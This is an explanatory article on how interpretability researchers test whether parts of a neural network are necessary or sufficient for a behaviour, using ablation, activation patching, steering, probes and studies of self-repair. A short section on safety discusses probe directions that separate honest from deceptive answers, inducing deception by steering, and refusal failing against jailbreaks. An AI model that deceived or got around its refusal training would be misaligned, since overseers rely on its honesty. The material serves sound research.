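# Necessity and sufficiency tests of neural network mechanisms

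## What does it mean for part of a network to be needed or enough?

Researchers use necessity and sufficiency tests to check whether a part of a trained neural network produces a particular behaviour. They change what the part does while the network runs and observe what happens to the behaviour. Removing the part's contribution tests whether the behaviour needs it (necessity), and adding that contribution to a run that lacks it tests whether it is enough to produce the behaviour (sufficiency). Both tests belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's outputs by reverse-engineering the computation inside it. Researchers in this field mostly study transformers, the kind of network behind current large language models.

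A competent language model completes the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, completes sentences of this form (their version names Mary first). The rule is to output whichever of the two names appears only once. Finding the parts of the network that carry out this rule takes experiments.

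### How a transformer scores the next word

A transformer first splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, one version of Meta's Llama splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a browser tool for teaching these methods to non-experts. The transformer then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is hundreds of entries long in a small model and can be tens of thousands long in a large one.

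Each layer then takes the current vectors as input, computes something from them, and adds the result to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any point, it is the sum of the original token vectors and the outputs of all the layers so far. Earlier layers can affect later ones only through this stream, which does no processing of its own.

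Two kinds of part add to the stream. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. A head working at the last word of the example can copy information from the position of "Mary" into the position where the model makes its prediction, though no head can draw on a word that comes later in the text. MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron) transform the vector at each position separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. If $x$ stands for the stream as it enters a layer and $h_j$ for the output of head $j$, the layer performs two updates:

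$$x' = x + \sum_{j=1}^{12} h_j(x), \qquad x'' = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(x')$$

Many of the experiments are possible because the first update is a sum. The heads in a layer run in parallel and add their outputs separately, so a researcher can replace one head's output and leave the other eleven unchanged. Later layers will still respond to the change.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix that yields one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula then converts the logits into probabilities. For the example sentence, the usual measure of success is the logit difference:

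$$\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{John}), \qquad \frac{P(\text{Mary})}{P(\text{John})} = e^{\mathrm{LD}}$$

A positive value means that the model scores the right name above the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences of this type, Wang and colleagues found an average logit difference of 3.56, with the right name ahead in 99.3% of cases. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The right name's probability averaged only 49%, because much of the rest goes to continuations that are neither name, which the logit difference leaves out. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference more than the other common measures, partly because it doesn't change when a part of the network raises the scores of all names equally. The logit difference is also close to a sum of what the individual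 parts contribute, as the residual stream is.

A component is any part of the network that researchers can intervene on separately, such as a head, an MLP layer or a single neuron. Its activation is the set of numbers it outputs on a given input. A direction, or feature, is a line in the space of possible activations along which researchers claim the model represents a concept. If GPT-2 small has a direction for "this name has already appeared", its activations should lie further along that line when a name repeats. A circuit is a set of components and their connections that researchers claim carries out a behaviour, such as the 26 attention heads that Wang and colleagues identified for the example sentence.

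### A fuse and a lamp

A desk lamp goes dark when someone removes the fuse from its plug, so the fuse is necessary for light. It is not sufficient, because a lamp with a fuse but no bulb stays dark. Now suppose a second lamp also has a battery that can power it when the mains fails. During a power cut, connecting the battery is sufficient to light the lamp. The battery is not necessary, because disconnecting it while the mains is on changes nothing. Neither property therefore implies the other.

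Whether a part is needed or enough depends on the state of the other parts. If someone has bridged the fuse holder with a strip of metal, the lamp stays lit without its fuse. If a blown fuse is the only thing wrong with the lamp, a new fuse is enough to restore the light, but the same fuse would not light a lamp without a bulb.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* finds the terms "necessary" and "sufficient" systematically ambiguous, so anyone who applies them to a network has to define them. A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without the component's normal activity, on the prompts tested and with the rest of the network as it was. A component is sufficient if supplying its activity brings about the behaviour, which can mean at least three things: the activity restores the behaviour in a run where an altered prompt had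 removed it, induces the behaviour when a researcher artificially amplifies that activity, or sustains the behaviour after the researcher has disabled everything else.

A component can pass one test of sufficiency and fail a similar one. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) disabled a small set of attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which damaged its ability to add and subtract clock times. Restoring the leading head's normal activation over the same prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then moved the heads' state from an addition prompt into a matched subtraction prompt to see whether the model would add. The score of the addition answer rose, but it rose slightly more in a control where the patch involved no change of operation, so the experiment gave no evidence that the heads could carry the operation into another prompt.

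Neuroscientists were already using lesions to test necessity and stimulation to test sufficiency. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* describes lesions as the long-standing gold standard for necessity, and *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* presents stimulation as the matching test of sufficiency. The results of these tests also depend on background conditions. For example, several studies had judged the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, unnecessary for retrieving memories, although activity in it can be enough to trigger retrieval. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* discusses this case and concludes that when a test finds a brain area unnecessary, it shows the area to be dispensable only "given a defined set of conditions".

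### The interventions

Most of the experiments compare two prompts. The clean prompt elicits the behaviour, here a higher score for "Mary" than for "John". The corrupted prompt is nearly identical but changed to remove the behaviour, for instance "When John and Mary went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". No name repeats in it, so it contains nothing that favours Mary over John, and the logit difference should be near zero apart from any general bias in the model towards one of the names. Components that handle English grammar, or that predict that a name comes next, behave much the same on both prompts, so comparing the two runs mostly isolates the processing of the repeated name.

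Researchers use four main interventions:

- *Ablation* replaces a component's activation with zero, an average or an unrelated value during an otherwise normal run. If the logit difference collapses, the behaviour needed something that the component normally supplies.
- *Noising* takes the component's activation from the corrupted run and writes it into the clean run. If the logit difference falls, the model needs the component's clean activation to maintain the behaviour.
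- *Denoising* takes the activation from the clean run and writes it into the corrupted run. If the logit difference rises towards its clean value, that activation is enough to restore the behaviour.
- *Steering* adds a multiple $\alpha$ of a direction $d$ to an activation $a$ during a run, so that $a$ becomes $a + \alpha d$. If the behaviour appears where it otherwise would not, the direction is enough to induce it at that strength and in that context; a negative $\alpha$ serves to suppress a behaviour.

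Activation patching can be run in two directions, noising and denoising, so it can test necessity as well as sufficiency. Lincroft and colleagues use a common shorthand that treats it as a test of sufficiency alone. In their example, a researcher copies an activation from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris", they conclude that the activation was causally sufficient for that answer. This is right for "Paris", but the same patch also stops the model from answering "Rome". For a researcher trying to explain "Rome", this would be a noising experiment, and the result would show something about necessity.

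Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) also use the shorthand in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, where they write that patching identifies only a sufficient handle on a behaviour. They use a stricter sense of necessity, in which calling a component necessary is a claim about what the model would have output on one particular input without it. Such a claim requires further assumptions about what stays fixed. In the weaker sense defined above, relative to the prompts tested, noising is a necessity test, and Joshi and colleagues recommend running patches in both directions. Heimersheim and Nanda, who set out the distinction in detail, stress that a result in one direction does not imply the corresponding result in the other. A report that "patching head X had a large effect" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which run supplied the activation and which run received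 it.

### Why a probe shows neither

Many claims about what a model represents rest instead on probes. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a label from a model's activations. For example, a researcher could train a probe to tell from GPT-2 small's activations whether the repeated name is John or Mary. High accuracy would show that a simple classifier can extract this information from the activations. It would not show that the model uses the information, because probing doesn't test whether changing the activations changes the model's output.

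*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out that a probe can score well just by memorising which words carry which label, and that researchers introduced control tasks with random labels to catch this. To find out whether a model relies on the information a probe finds, researchers have to intervene on the model. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues removed the direction a probe had located and measured how much the model's performance dropped. They found that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily reflect how much the information matters to the task.

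Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran a finer version of this test on a probe for truth in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They had instructed the model to judge factual statements wrongly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. They ranked the features by how closely each lined up with the probe, and again by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to small changes in each feature. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Ablating features from this overlap flipped up to 27% of the model's answers. Ablating equally large sets that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random sets flipped 1%.

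The 27% is less surprising given that Tiwari and colleagues chose those features partly for their influence on the answer. The low figure for the features that only the probe weighted heavily is more informative, because it means that someone who picked features by their fit to the probe would mostly have picked ones with little effect on the model's answers. The gap was smaller in a stricter test, where the researchers ranked features on one half of the statements and ablated them on the other. Ablating the overlap set then flipped 12% of answers and ablating the probe-only set flipped 8.5%, both well above the 1% for random features. So the probe-only features also have some effect on the answers, and the probe's accuracy doesn't show which of the features it reads matter.

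### Why the difference matters for safety

These distinctions matter when someone argues from a model's internals that the model is safe. Suppose researchers find a direction that a probe can use to separate a model's honest answers from its deceptive ones. If adding the direction makes the model deceive, they can induce deception, but the model's own deception may not involve that direction. If removing the direction stops the deception, then the deception needed it on the prompts they tried. It could still return on other prompts, or through a backup component that takes over when the usual one is missing. A safety team that plans to delete the direction relies on different facts about the model than one that plans to monitor it, and a single experiment is unlikely to establish both.

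Joshi and colleagues make the same point about refusal, a model's habit of declining harmful requests. An intervention that changes how often a model refuses supports a claim about the conditions tested, but not the claim that researchers have found *the* mechanism of refusal or that the result will hold against new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they judged that readers could take roughly half to assert more than the reported method establishes. The count depends on how strictly one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", and they attribute the pattern to the field's unsettled terminology rather than to unreliable findings.

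## What does removing a component show?

A transformer cannot run with a component's output missing, so every ablation has to replace that output with some other value. The choice of value changes what the ablation tests and heavily affects the size of the effect.

### Choosing the replacement

The simplest replacement is zero. The experiment then measures how the model performs when the component adds nothing to the residual stream, which few components ever do in a normal run. Later layers may depend on a component's average output as a fixed offset. Zero ablation removes that offset along with any information the output carries about the particular prompt. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation in GPT-2 small and suspected that removing the offset was the cause.

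They switched to mean ablation, which replaces the activation with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever stays the same, so what is removed depends on the choice of set. An average over the task's own sentences would have preserved the information that some name repeats, which the model needs to answer. They therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, separately for each sentence template to preserve the grammatical information at each position. The ablation then tests whether the behaviour needs the information about these particular names in the component's output. A mean can still be an abnormal value. For example, a component that outputs only 8 or 10 can have a mean of 9, which it never outputs.

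Resampling avoids that problem by replacing the component's activation with one copied from a run on another prompt, which is a value the component really produces. This value may clash with the rest of the stream, which still comes from the original prompt. If the other prompt is random, the experiment tests whether the behaviour needs anything specific to the original prompt. If it is a matched corrupted prompt, the experiment is called noising, and it tests whether the behaviour needs the one feature that differs between the two prompts.

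All of these replacements can do damage in two ways, which Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), call deletion and spoofing. Deletion means that later layers lose information they would have used. Spoofing means that the replacement feeds them false information, so that the model treats the prompt as a different one or ends up in a state that it never met in training. Only deletion measures how much the model relies on the component. To keep spoofing as small as possible, Li and Janson search for the single constant that does the least harm:

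$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[L\big(M(x; a),\, M(x)\big)\big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's normal prediction on prompt $x$, $M(x; a)$ is its prediction with the component fixed at $a$, and $L$ measures how far apart the two predictions are. Gradient descent, starting from the mean, finds $a^*$. The test then measures how well the model could do without any information from the component about the prompt.

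No other replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average, so any extra damage from using zero, the mean or a random prompt's activation must come from spoofing. Li and Janson measured the damage for the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small on the name task. They also compared each method's ranking of the components with the ranking from noising with a matched prompt.

| Replacement | Damage from the best constant, as a share of the damage from this replacement (median component) | Rank correlation with noising from a matched prompt |
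|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Activation from a random prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Best constant | 100% | 0.907 |
| Activation from a matched prompt | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, spoofing caused nearly nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation. Even mean ablation did three times as much damage as the best constant. But researchers fit the best constant to the task, so it can supply information that helps on average across the task's prompts, such as that a name comes next. A component that supplied only that information would look useless.

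A researcher can also remove one direction and leave the rest of an activation alone. If $d$ is a direction of length 1, projecting it out means subtracting the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$a' = a - (a \cdot d)\,d$$

Removing the part of an activation that lies along a direction $d$ tests whether the behaviour depends on the information there. This disturbs much less of the activation than removing a whole head, but it is still a zero ablation along $d$, so it carries the same risk of removing an offset that later layers rely on. Replacing the value along $d$ with its average reduces that risk. In either case, the result is about the direction rather than the concept researchers have associated with it, because part of the concept may lie along other directions and other concepts may share $d$.

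Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. They take a matched pair of prompts, $x$ and $x'$, and the component's activation along one direction on each. Let $m$ be the midpoint of the two activations and $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$ the contrast between them. Replacing the activation on $x$ with a value $v$ then amounts to a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

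A dose of $+1$ leaves the activation unchanged, $0$ moves it to the midpoint between its values on the two prompts, and $-1$ replaces it with its value on the other prompt. If the activation is 10 on the current prompt and 8 on the other, then $m = 9$ and $\Delta = -2$. Setting it to 9 gives a dose of $0$. Setting it to zero gives a dose of $-9$, which moves the activation five times as far as a full swap would. Replacing it with a random activation from an equal mixture of the two kinds of prompt gives a dose of either $+1$ or $-1$, so half the time the ablation changes nothing.

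The dose also varies from prompt to prompt because the formula divides by the contrast, so a pair with a small contrast receives a large dose. Ahmad and colleagues checked this for heads 9.6 and 9.9 (heads 6 and 9 in layer 9, counting from zero), two of the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified. Under mean ablation, the median dose was very close to 0 for both heads. But 40% of prompt pairs with head 9.6 and 8% with head 9.9 received a dose outside the range from $-1$ to $+1$, which is beyond both values that the pair itself produces.

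### A drop in performance

If ablating a component makes the logit difference collapse, this shows only that the behaviour depends on the component for the prompts tested and the replacement used. A less disruptive replacement might have left the behaviour intact.

A drop in performance after a component is removed doesn't show that the component carries the information the task is about. In the name task, a component could matter because its output indicates which name to give, or because it supplies something that almost every later computation uses, whatever the names are. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small's first MLP layer was the only MLP layer whose removal, on its own, seriously damaged performance on the name task, but this result doesn't show whether the layer has anything to do with names.

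In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) try to distinguish components that provide generic support from those that carry content specific to the prompt. They intervene on the same component in two separate runs, replacing its activation with one from another prompt (the donor) in the first and setting it to zero in the second. A component that provides generic support should provide much the same support on either prompt, so replacing its activation should do little harm and zeroing it should do a lot. If the component carries prompt-specific content, replacing its activation should do more harm than zeroing it, because the donor supplies the wrong content.

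They call the method Interchange-Group Sobol Decomposition, after a family of statistics that divide up the variance of an output. Let $Y$ be the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one on the unmodified run, and $Y_{\text{swap}}$ and $Y_{\text{zero}}$ its values after each intervention. Then

$$S_{\text{swap}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - Y_{\text{swap}})^2\big]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}, \qquad S_{\text{zero}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - Y_{\text{zero}})^2\big]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}, \qquad \delta = S_{\text{swap}} - S_{\text{zero}}$$

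The denominator is the average squared difference between the scores of two randomly drawn prompts, so a value of 1 means the intervention disturbs the answer about as much as substituting an unrelated prompt. A positive $\delta$ suggests content, and a negative one suggests generic support. To avoid needless disruption from the swaps, Guo and colleagues chose each donor from the ten prompts most similar to the original in the size of their logit difference and in each layer's contribution to it.

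They tested GPT-2 small and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 500 matched pairs for each of three tasks, intervening only at the last position in the prompt. The clearest result came from factual recall in GPT-2 small, where they compared 24 parts, an attention layer and an MLP layer from each of the model's 12 layers. The swap-based measure ranked the first MLP layer 1st of the 24, while zero ablation ranked it 9th. Two other standard measures ranked it 11th and 13th; the first reads each part's contribution to the answer directly off its output, and the second estimates the effect of patching from gradients. Swapping the first MLP layer's output did 2.31 times as much damage as zeroing it, with $\delta = 0.103$. In one example, the model ranked "Yahoo" first as the completion of "Yahoo! Tech is owned by". After a swap from the prompt "Cologne Carnival can be found in", "Yahoo" fell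 to 95th.

Each prompt pairs a subject (such as a company) with a relation (such as "is owned by"). To identify the content, Guo and colleagues varied whether the donor shared the original's subject, its relation or neither, with 141 pairs for each kind of donor. For the first MLP layer, $S_{\text{swap}}$ was 0.214 when both differed, 0.172 when the subject was the same and 0.081 when the relation was the same, so the swap mostly disrupted the relation. The attention layer in layer 9 showed the reverse pattern. Its effect fell from 0.067 to 0.014 when the donor shared the subject, which fits earlier evidence that late attention layers retrieve facts about the subject.

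The experiment shows that the first MLP layer supplies more than generic support on this task, and that zero ablation understates its role. The "content" it supplies may be quite modest. At the last position, the layer has received little beyond the final word and whatever one attention layer has added to it, so part of the effect may come from making a prompt that ends in "by" look as if it ends in "in". Li and Janson would count much of the damage from a swap as spoofing and try to minimise it, whereas Guo and colleagues treat that damage as their signal. The two aims are compatible as long as nobody reads the swap score as a measure of how badly the model would do without the component.

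Researchers can also detect generic support by measuring how removal affects other tasks. In *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues score a set of heads by the damage its removal does to the target task, minus the average damage it does to other tasks. They scored the heads that a gradient-based method had selected in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On four of five tasks, removing those heads hurt the target task as much as removing the heads selected by the strongest competing methods. But the score was negative on three of the five tasks, meaning that the removal hurt other tasks more, on average, than the target task. The method had tended to select the same heads for every task.

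### When nothing breaks

A model can use a component even when ablating it has little effect. The best-known example is the name task in GPT-2 small. Three heads that Wang and colleagues call Name Movers attend from the last position to the remaining name and copy it into the output. They contribute more directly to the right answer than any other heads, but when the researchers removed all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

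Other heads had taken over the copying. Wang and colleagues gave the name Backup Name Movers to the eight with the largest direct influence after the removal. Before the removal, four of them had behaved much like weaker Name Movers, while the other four attended to the names in other ways. A researcher who only removed the three main heads would have concluded that the model barely used them. When either of two routes is enough, the system behaves like a logical OR, and a researcher learns little about one route by removing it alone.

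Similarly, GPT-2 small needs the MLP layers after the first as a group to do the name task, even though none of them looks necessary on its own. The model still performed well when Wang and colleagues removed any one of these layers, but it could not do the task at all when they removed all eleven.

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads were a product of dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages spare capacity. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found evidence that dropout was not the whole explanation. When they ablated one attention layer in a language model that was recalling facts, another compensated, and this happened even in models trained without dropout. They also found that late MLP layers normally lower the score of the model's most likely next word. Such a layer can compensate for a lost component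 by lowering the score less, without doing any of what that component did.

Later work on this phenomenon, called self-repair, found several causes. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) attributed part of it to LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the next computation uses it. If removing a head shrinks the stream by a tenth, the rescaling enlarges what remains by about 11%, including any support for the right answer. They attributed another part to a few neurons that normally cancel some of a head's output and stop doing so when the head is removed. They concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

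### Looking for the backups

If backups only reveal themselves after a removal, researchers can look for them there. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, start from a set of components $S$ that they already believe to be the main route. They ablate each other component $u$ twice, once in the intact network and once in a network that has already lost $S$. The score is the growth in the effect:

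$$\mathrm{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - \mathcal{E}(u \mid S \text{ present})$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change in the model's predictions over its whole vocabulary. A head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, however important it is. A backup scores high because its removal makes more difference once the main heads have gone. The method doesn't need to know the right answer, though it does need someone to supply $S$.

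Gong and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 small, with the three Name Movers as $S$ and the eight Backup Name Movers as the heads to find among the other 141. They measured success by the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen non-backup head, which is 0.5 for guessing. Their method scored 0.941. The best method that used only the intact network scored 0.665, and ranking heads by effect size after the removal, without the subtraction, scored 0.758.

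Gong and colleagues tested whether any sufficiently damaging removal would activate the same heads. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that matched the Name Movers in depth and in the damage their removal caused. When they removed the 16 best-matched sets instead, the score fell to about 0.40. LayerNorm doesn't explain the result either. When they fixed its rescaling at the normal values, the score rose to 0.983, because most of the growth that disappeared belonged to heads that were not backups.

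They also tested whether these heads do the repairing. Removing the Name Movers lowered the logit difference by 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. They then removed the Name Movers again but froze other heads at their outputs from the intact network, so that those heads could not compensate. Freezing the eight known backups lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Freezing the eight heads that scored highest on their method lowered it by a further 0.90, compared with an average of 0.27 for eight random heads, with a wide spread. The method therefore finds heads that do much of the repairing, and some of them are apparently not on the original list of backups.

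The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. Across twelve further tests, covering four kinds of attention head, the ranking agreed with the measured repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the researchers used the method to extend circuits for induction (continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text). The heads it chose did better than random ones in all eight models, but they beat the obvious alternative, the model's next-strongest induction heads, in only five. To test completeness, the researchers also added their top eight heads to an incomplete version of the name circuit and compared how the circuit and the full model responded to losing the Name Movers. The added heads reduced the gap between the two responses from 0.47 to 0.24. Ranking heads by effect size after the removal reduced the gap further, to 0.18, even though that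 ranking is worse at identifying the known backups, so a smaller gap does not prove that the method found the right heads.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues use the freezing step for a different purpose. In a standard philosophical puzzle about causation, two children, Suzy and Billy, both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw seems to make no difference even though it broke the bottle. One solution is to hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit. The bottle then survives if Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw counts as the cause.

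In a network, the equivalent is to hold components downstream of an ablation at the values they had in the clean run. Let $Y(x, M, W)$ be the model's score on prompt $x$, where $M$ stands for the values of the components under test and $W$ for those of the components held fixed. For a clean prompt $x$ and a corrupted prompt $x'$, the noising effect becomes

$$Y\big(x,\, M(x),\, W(x)\big) - Y\big(x,\, M(x'),\, W(x)\big)$$

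In GPT-2 small, the Name Movers had an effect of 0.14 under ordinary noising and their backups had an effect of 0.74, so a researcher would have ranked the backups as far more important. With downstream components held fixed, the effects were 1.16 for the Name Movers and 0.60 for the backups.

Nobody knows in advance which components to hold fixed, and trying every combination is infeasible. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore trained a search procedure, JuntaLearner, that draws sets of heads, noises each set as a whole, and gradually favours the heads whose sets do the most damage. It starts with large sets, which can contain a main head together with its backup, and moves on to smaller ones. Unlike Gong and colleagues' method, it doesn't need anyone to name the main route first. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran it on five tasks in each of three models, the largest being Llama-3.1-8B. They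 scored the damage from removing the chosen heads on a scale where 1 equals the damage from noising every head, with extra weight given to small circuits.

With one standard configuration per model, the search averaged 0.65, and plain noising of one head at a time averaged 0.64. Picking a configuration separately for each task and measure raised the search's average to 0.67. For damage to the target task minus damage to other tasks, the search averaged 0.48 with the standard configurations and 0.54 with the separately picked ones, while plain noising averaged 0.47. On the largest model, the search took about 15 minutes, and exact noising of every head took 97. So far, though, the search is only a modest remedy for self-repair. Holding all eligible downstream heads fixed during training lowered every score on GPT-2 small and Llama. On Qwen, it made the chosen heads more specific to their task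 but somewhat worsened the other two measures. Most of the benefit came from testing heads in sets.

### Does anything switch on?

Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea, suggested by the word "backup", that such a component is idle until the main one fails. They argue that previous studies couldn't distinguish a component that switches on after a failure from one that was responding in proportion all along, because those studies compared only "present" with "absent". They therefore varied the strength of the ablation.

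Their main experiments used a task in which four models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried much of the verdict: giving them the values from the matched opposite statement removed between 53% and 57% of the score difference between the right and wrong verdicts. The researchers moved these core neurons through a series of doses and measured how much each of 81 downstream directions contributed to the right verdict. If a direction switched on only after a failure, its contribution would stay flat and then climb. For 68 of the 81, a straight line described the response between doses of $+1$ and $-1$ reasonably well:

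$$E(\lambda) = b + \gamma\lambda$$

One neuron in Gemma-2-9B had a baseline $b$ of $-0.33$ on true statements and a slope $\gamma$ of $-0.73$. At the normal dose of $+1$ it contributes $-1.06$, so it works against the right verdict in the intact model. At a dose of 0 it contributes $-0.33$, and at $-1$ it contributes $+0.40$. A researcher who compared only the intact model with one whose core neurons were neutral would see this neuron's contribution rise by 0.73 and might call it repair. On Ahmad and colleagues' account, the neuron was already opposing the core signal in proportion to that signal's strength, and its contribution rises because there is now less to oppose. They call directions with a negative slope counterweights, and 52 of the 68 were counterweights. They had selected the 81 for their visible links to words about truth and falsity, so the proportion may differ in the network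 as a whole.

Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two intermediate doses fairly well, accounting for 65% to 91% of the variation depending on the model, but a curve predicted them better. The data therefore support a smooth response over this range, but not an exactly linear one.

Ahmad and colleagues then tested GPT-2 small on the name task, varying the dose on two of the three Name Movers. Seven of the ten downstream heads in the published circuit responded linearly, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, at $-0.89$; the next steepest was $-0.13$. Wang and colleagues had already identified head 10.7 as a Negative Name Mover, a head that lowers the score of the name it attends to. Of the seven downstream heads that Ahmad and colleagues label as backups, five responded linearly with small slopes and two barely responded. On this account, much of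 the apparent repair in GPT-2 small comes from one head that suppresses less when there is less to suppress.

The three 2026 papers describe self-repair in different ways. Gong and colleagues describe it as a dormant branch of the circuit that becomes active after a failure, and they consider an explanation that omits this branch incomplete. Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat it as an interaction that hides the real cause and should be blocked so that the main heads are credited with their effects. Ahmad and colleagues think that the network doesn't react to damage in the cases they measured.

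"Dormant" seems too strong a word for the backup heads of GPT-2 small. Gong and colleagues measured a contribution of 0.57 from the backups before removing anything, and found that it grew step by step as they removed more of the Name Movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found an effect of 0.74 from noising the backups while the Name Movers were working normally. Idle heads could not have produced either number. The freezing test doesn't settle the question, because freezing a head that would have reduced its opposition lowers the logit difference, just as freezing a true backup does.

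The disagreement changes what a small ablation effect means. Suppose a downstream neuron cancels half of a head's signal in every normal run. Removing the head then removes only the half that was reaching the output, so the small effect accurately measures the head's net contribution. If instead a second head is inactive until the first is removed, the same small effect hides the fact that the first head was producing the whole result in normal runs. Necessity is defined with the rest of the network left as it was, which can mean either that the other components keep their weights and respond as they normally would, as in an ordinary ablation, or that they keep the exact activations they had, as in the experiments that freeze them.

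Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly silent backup is possible, and that measuring components one at a time in the intact network could not distinguish it from an irrelevant component. Their proof uses a constructed example, so it doesn't show that trained models contain such backups. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their linear account would fail for a component that barely responds in the normal range and becomes active only under ablation, and their experiments don't rule one out. Finding one in a trained model would require ablating the main component in increasing doses and observing another component's contribution stay at zero for the small doses and then rise.

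## What do activation patching and steering show?

Ablation and noising disrupt a component in a run where the behaviour occurs, to test whether the behaviour stops. Denoising and steering are applied to a run without the behaviour, to test whether the component's activity is enough to produce it.

### Denoising step by step

A denoising experiment takes three runs of the model:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the activations of the components of interest.
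2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, overwrite one component's activation with its saved clean value, and let all later layers respond.

The researcher repeats the third step for each component. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, express the result as the share of the behaviour that returns:

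$$\text{effect} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the logit difference is 3.5 on the clean prompt, 0 on the corrupted prompt and 2.8 after the patch, the patch restored 80% of the behaviour.

Heimersheim and Nanda use an invented circuit to show what such a result means. In their example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using only two components. An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the combination of the two words at that position and raises the score of "Prize". The corrupted prompt is two random words.

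Noising shows that the model needs the starting vectors for both words, as well as the head and the neuron, because corrupting any one of them breaks the completion. Denoising one part at a time restores the completion only at the neuron. Restoring the head's output brings back "Nobel" but leaves the second word random, and restoring the vector for "Peace" leaves "Nobel" missing. The neuron's saved activation is enough because the model computed it in the clean run, using both words and the head's output.

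Heimersheim and Nanda therefore say that denoising finds a cross-section of a circuit, meaning a set of activations that together carry all the information the later layers need. The neuron is one cross-section, and the head's output together with the vector for "Peace" is another. A successful patch shows that the model can finish the task from that point on, but not how it reached that point. In the extreme case, a researcher overwrites the last vector in the residual stream at the position where the model makes its prediction. This always restores the behaviour in full, because the model computes its scores from that vector alone, but it reveals nothing about the circuit.

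### Choosing the corrupted prompt

A patch can transfer only what differs between the two prompts. If the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in", patching between it and "The Louvre is in" finds components that deal with the landmark, while patching between it and the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" finds components that deal with the language. A component that only detects that the sentence is about a location would have the same activation on the Colosseum and Louvre prompts, so patching it would change nothing, even if the model's output depends on it.

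Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt a name-task prompt of the form "John and Mary … John", where the right answer is "Mary".

| Corrupted prompt | What differs from the clean prompt |
|---|---|
| John and Alice … John | Which name is the answer, with the sentence structure unchanged |
| John and Mary … Mary | The answer and its position in the sentence |
| Mary and John … Mary | The answer, but not its position |
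| John and Mary … Alice | Whether any name repeats |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All of the names, and whether any name repeats |

They recommend narrow changes for exploring, because these help identify what each component tracks. To check a finished circuit, they recommend prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

The choice of corrupted prompt also matters in the Nobel circuit. If the corrupted prompt replaces only "Nobel", giving "banana Peace", denoising the head is enough to restore "Prize" because "Peace" is still in place. Denoising the same head was not enough when both words were random.

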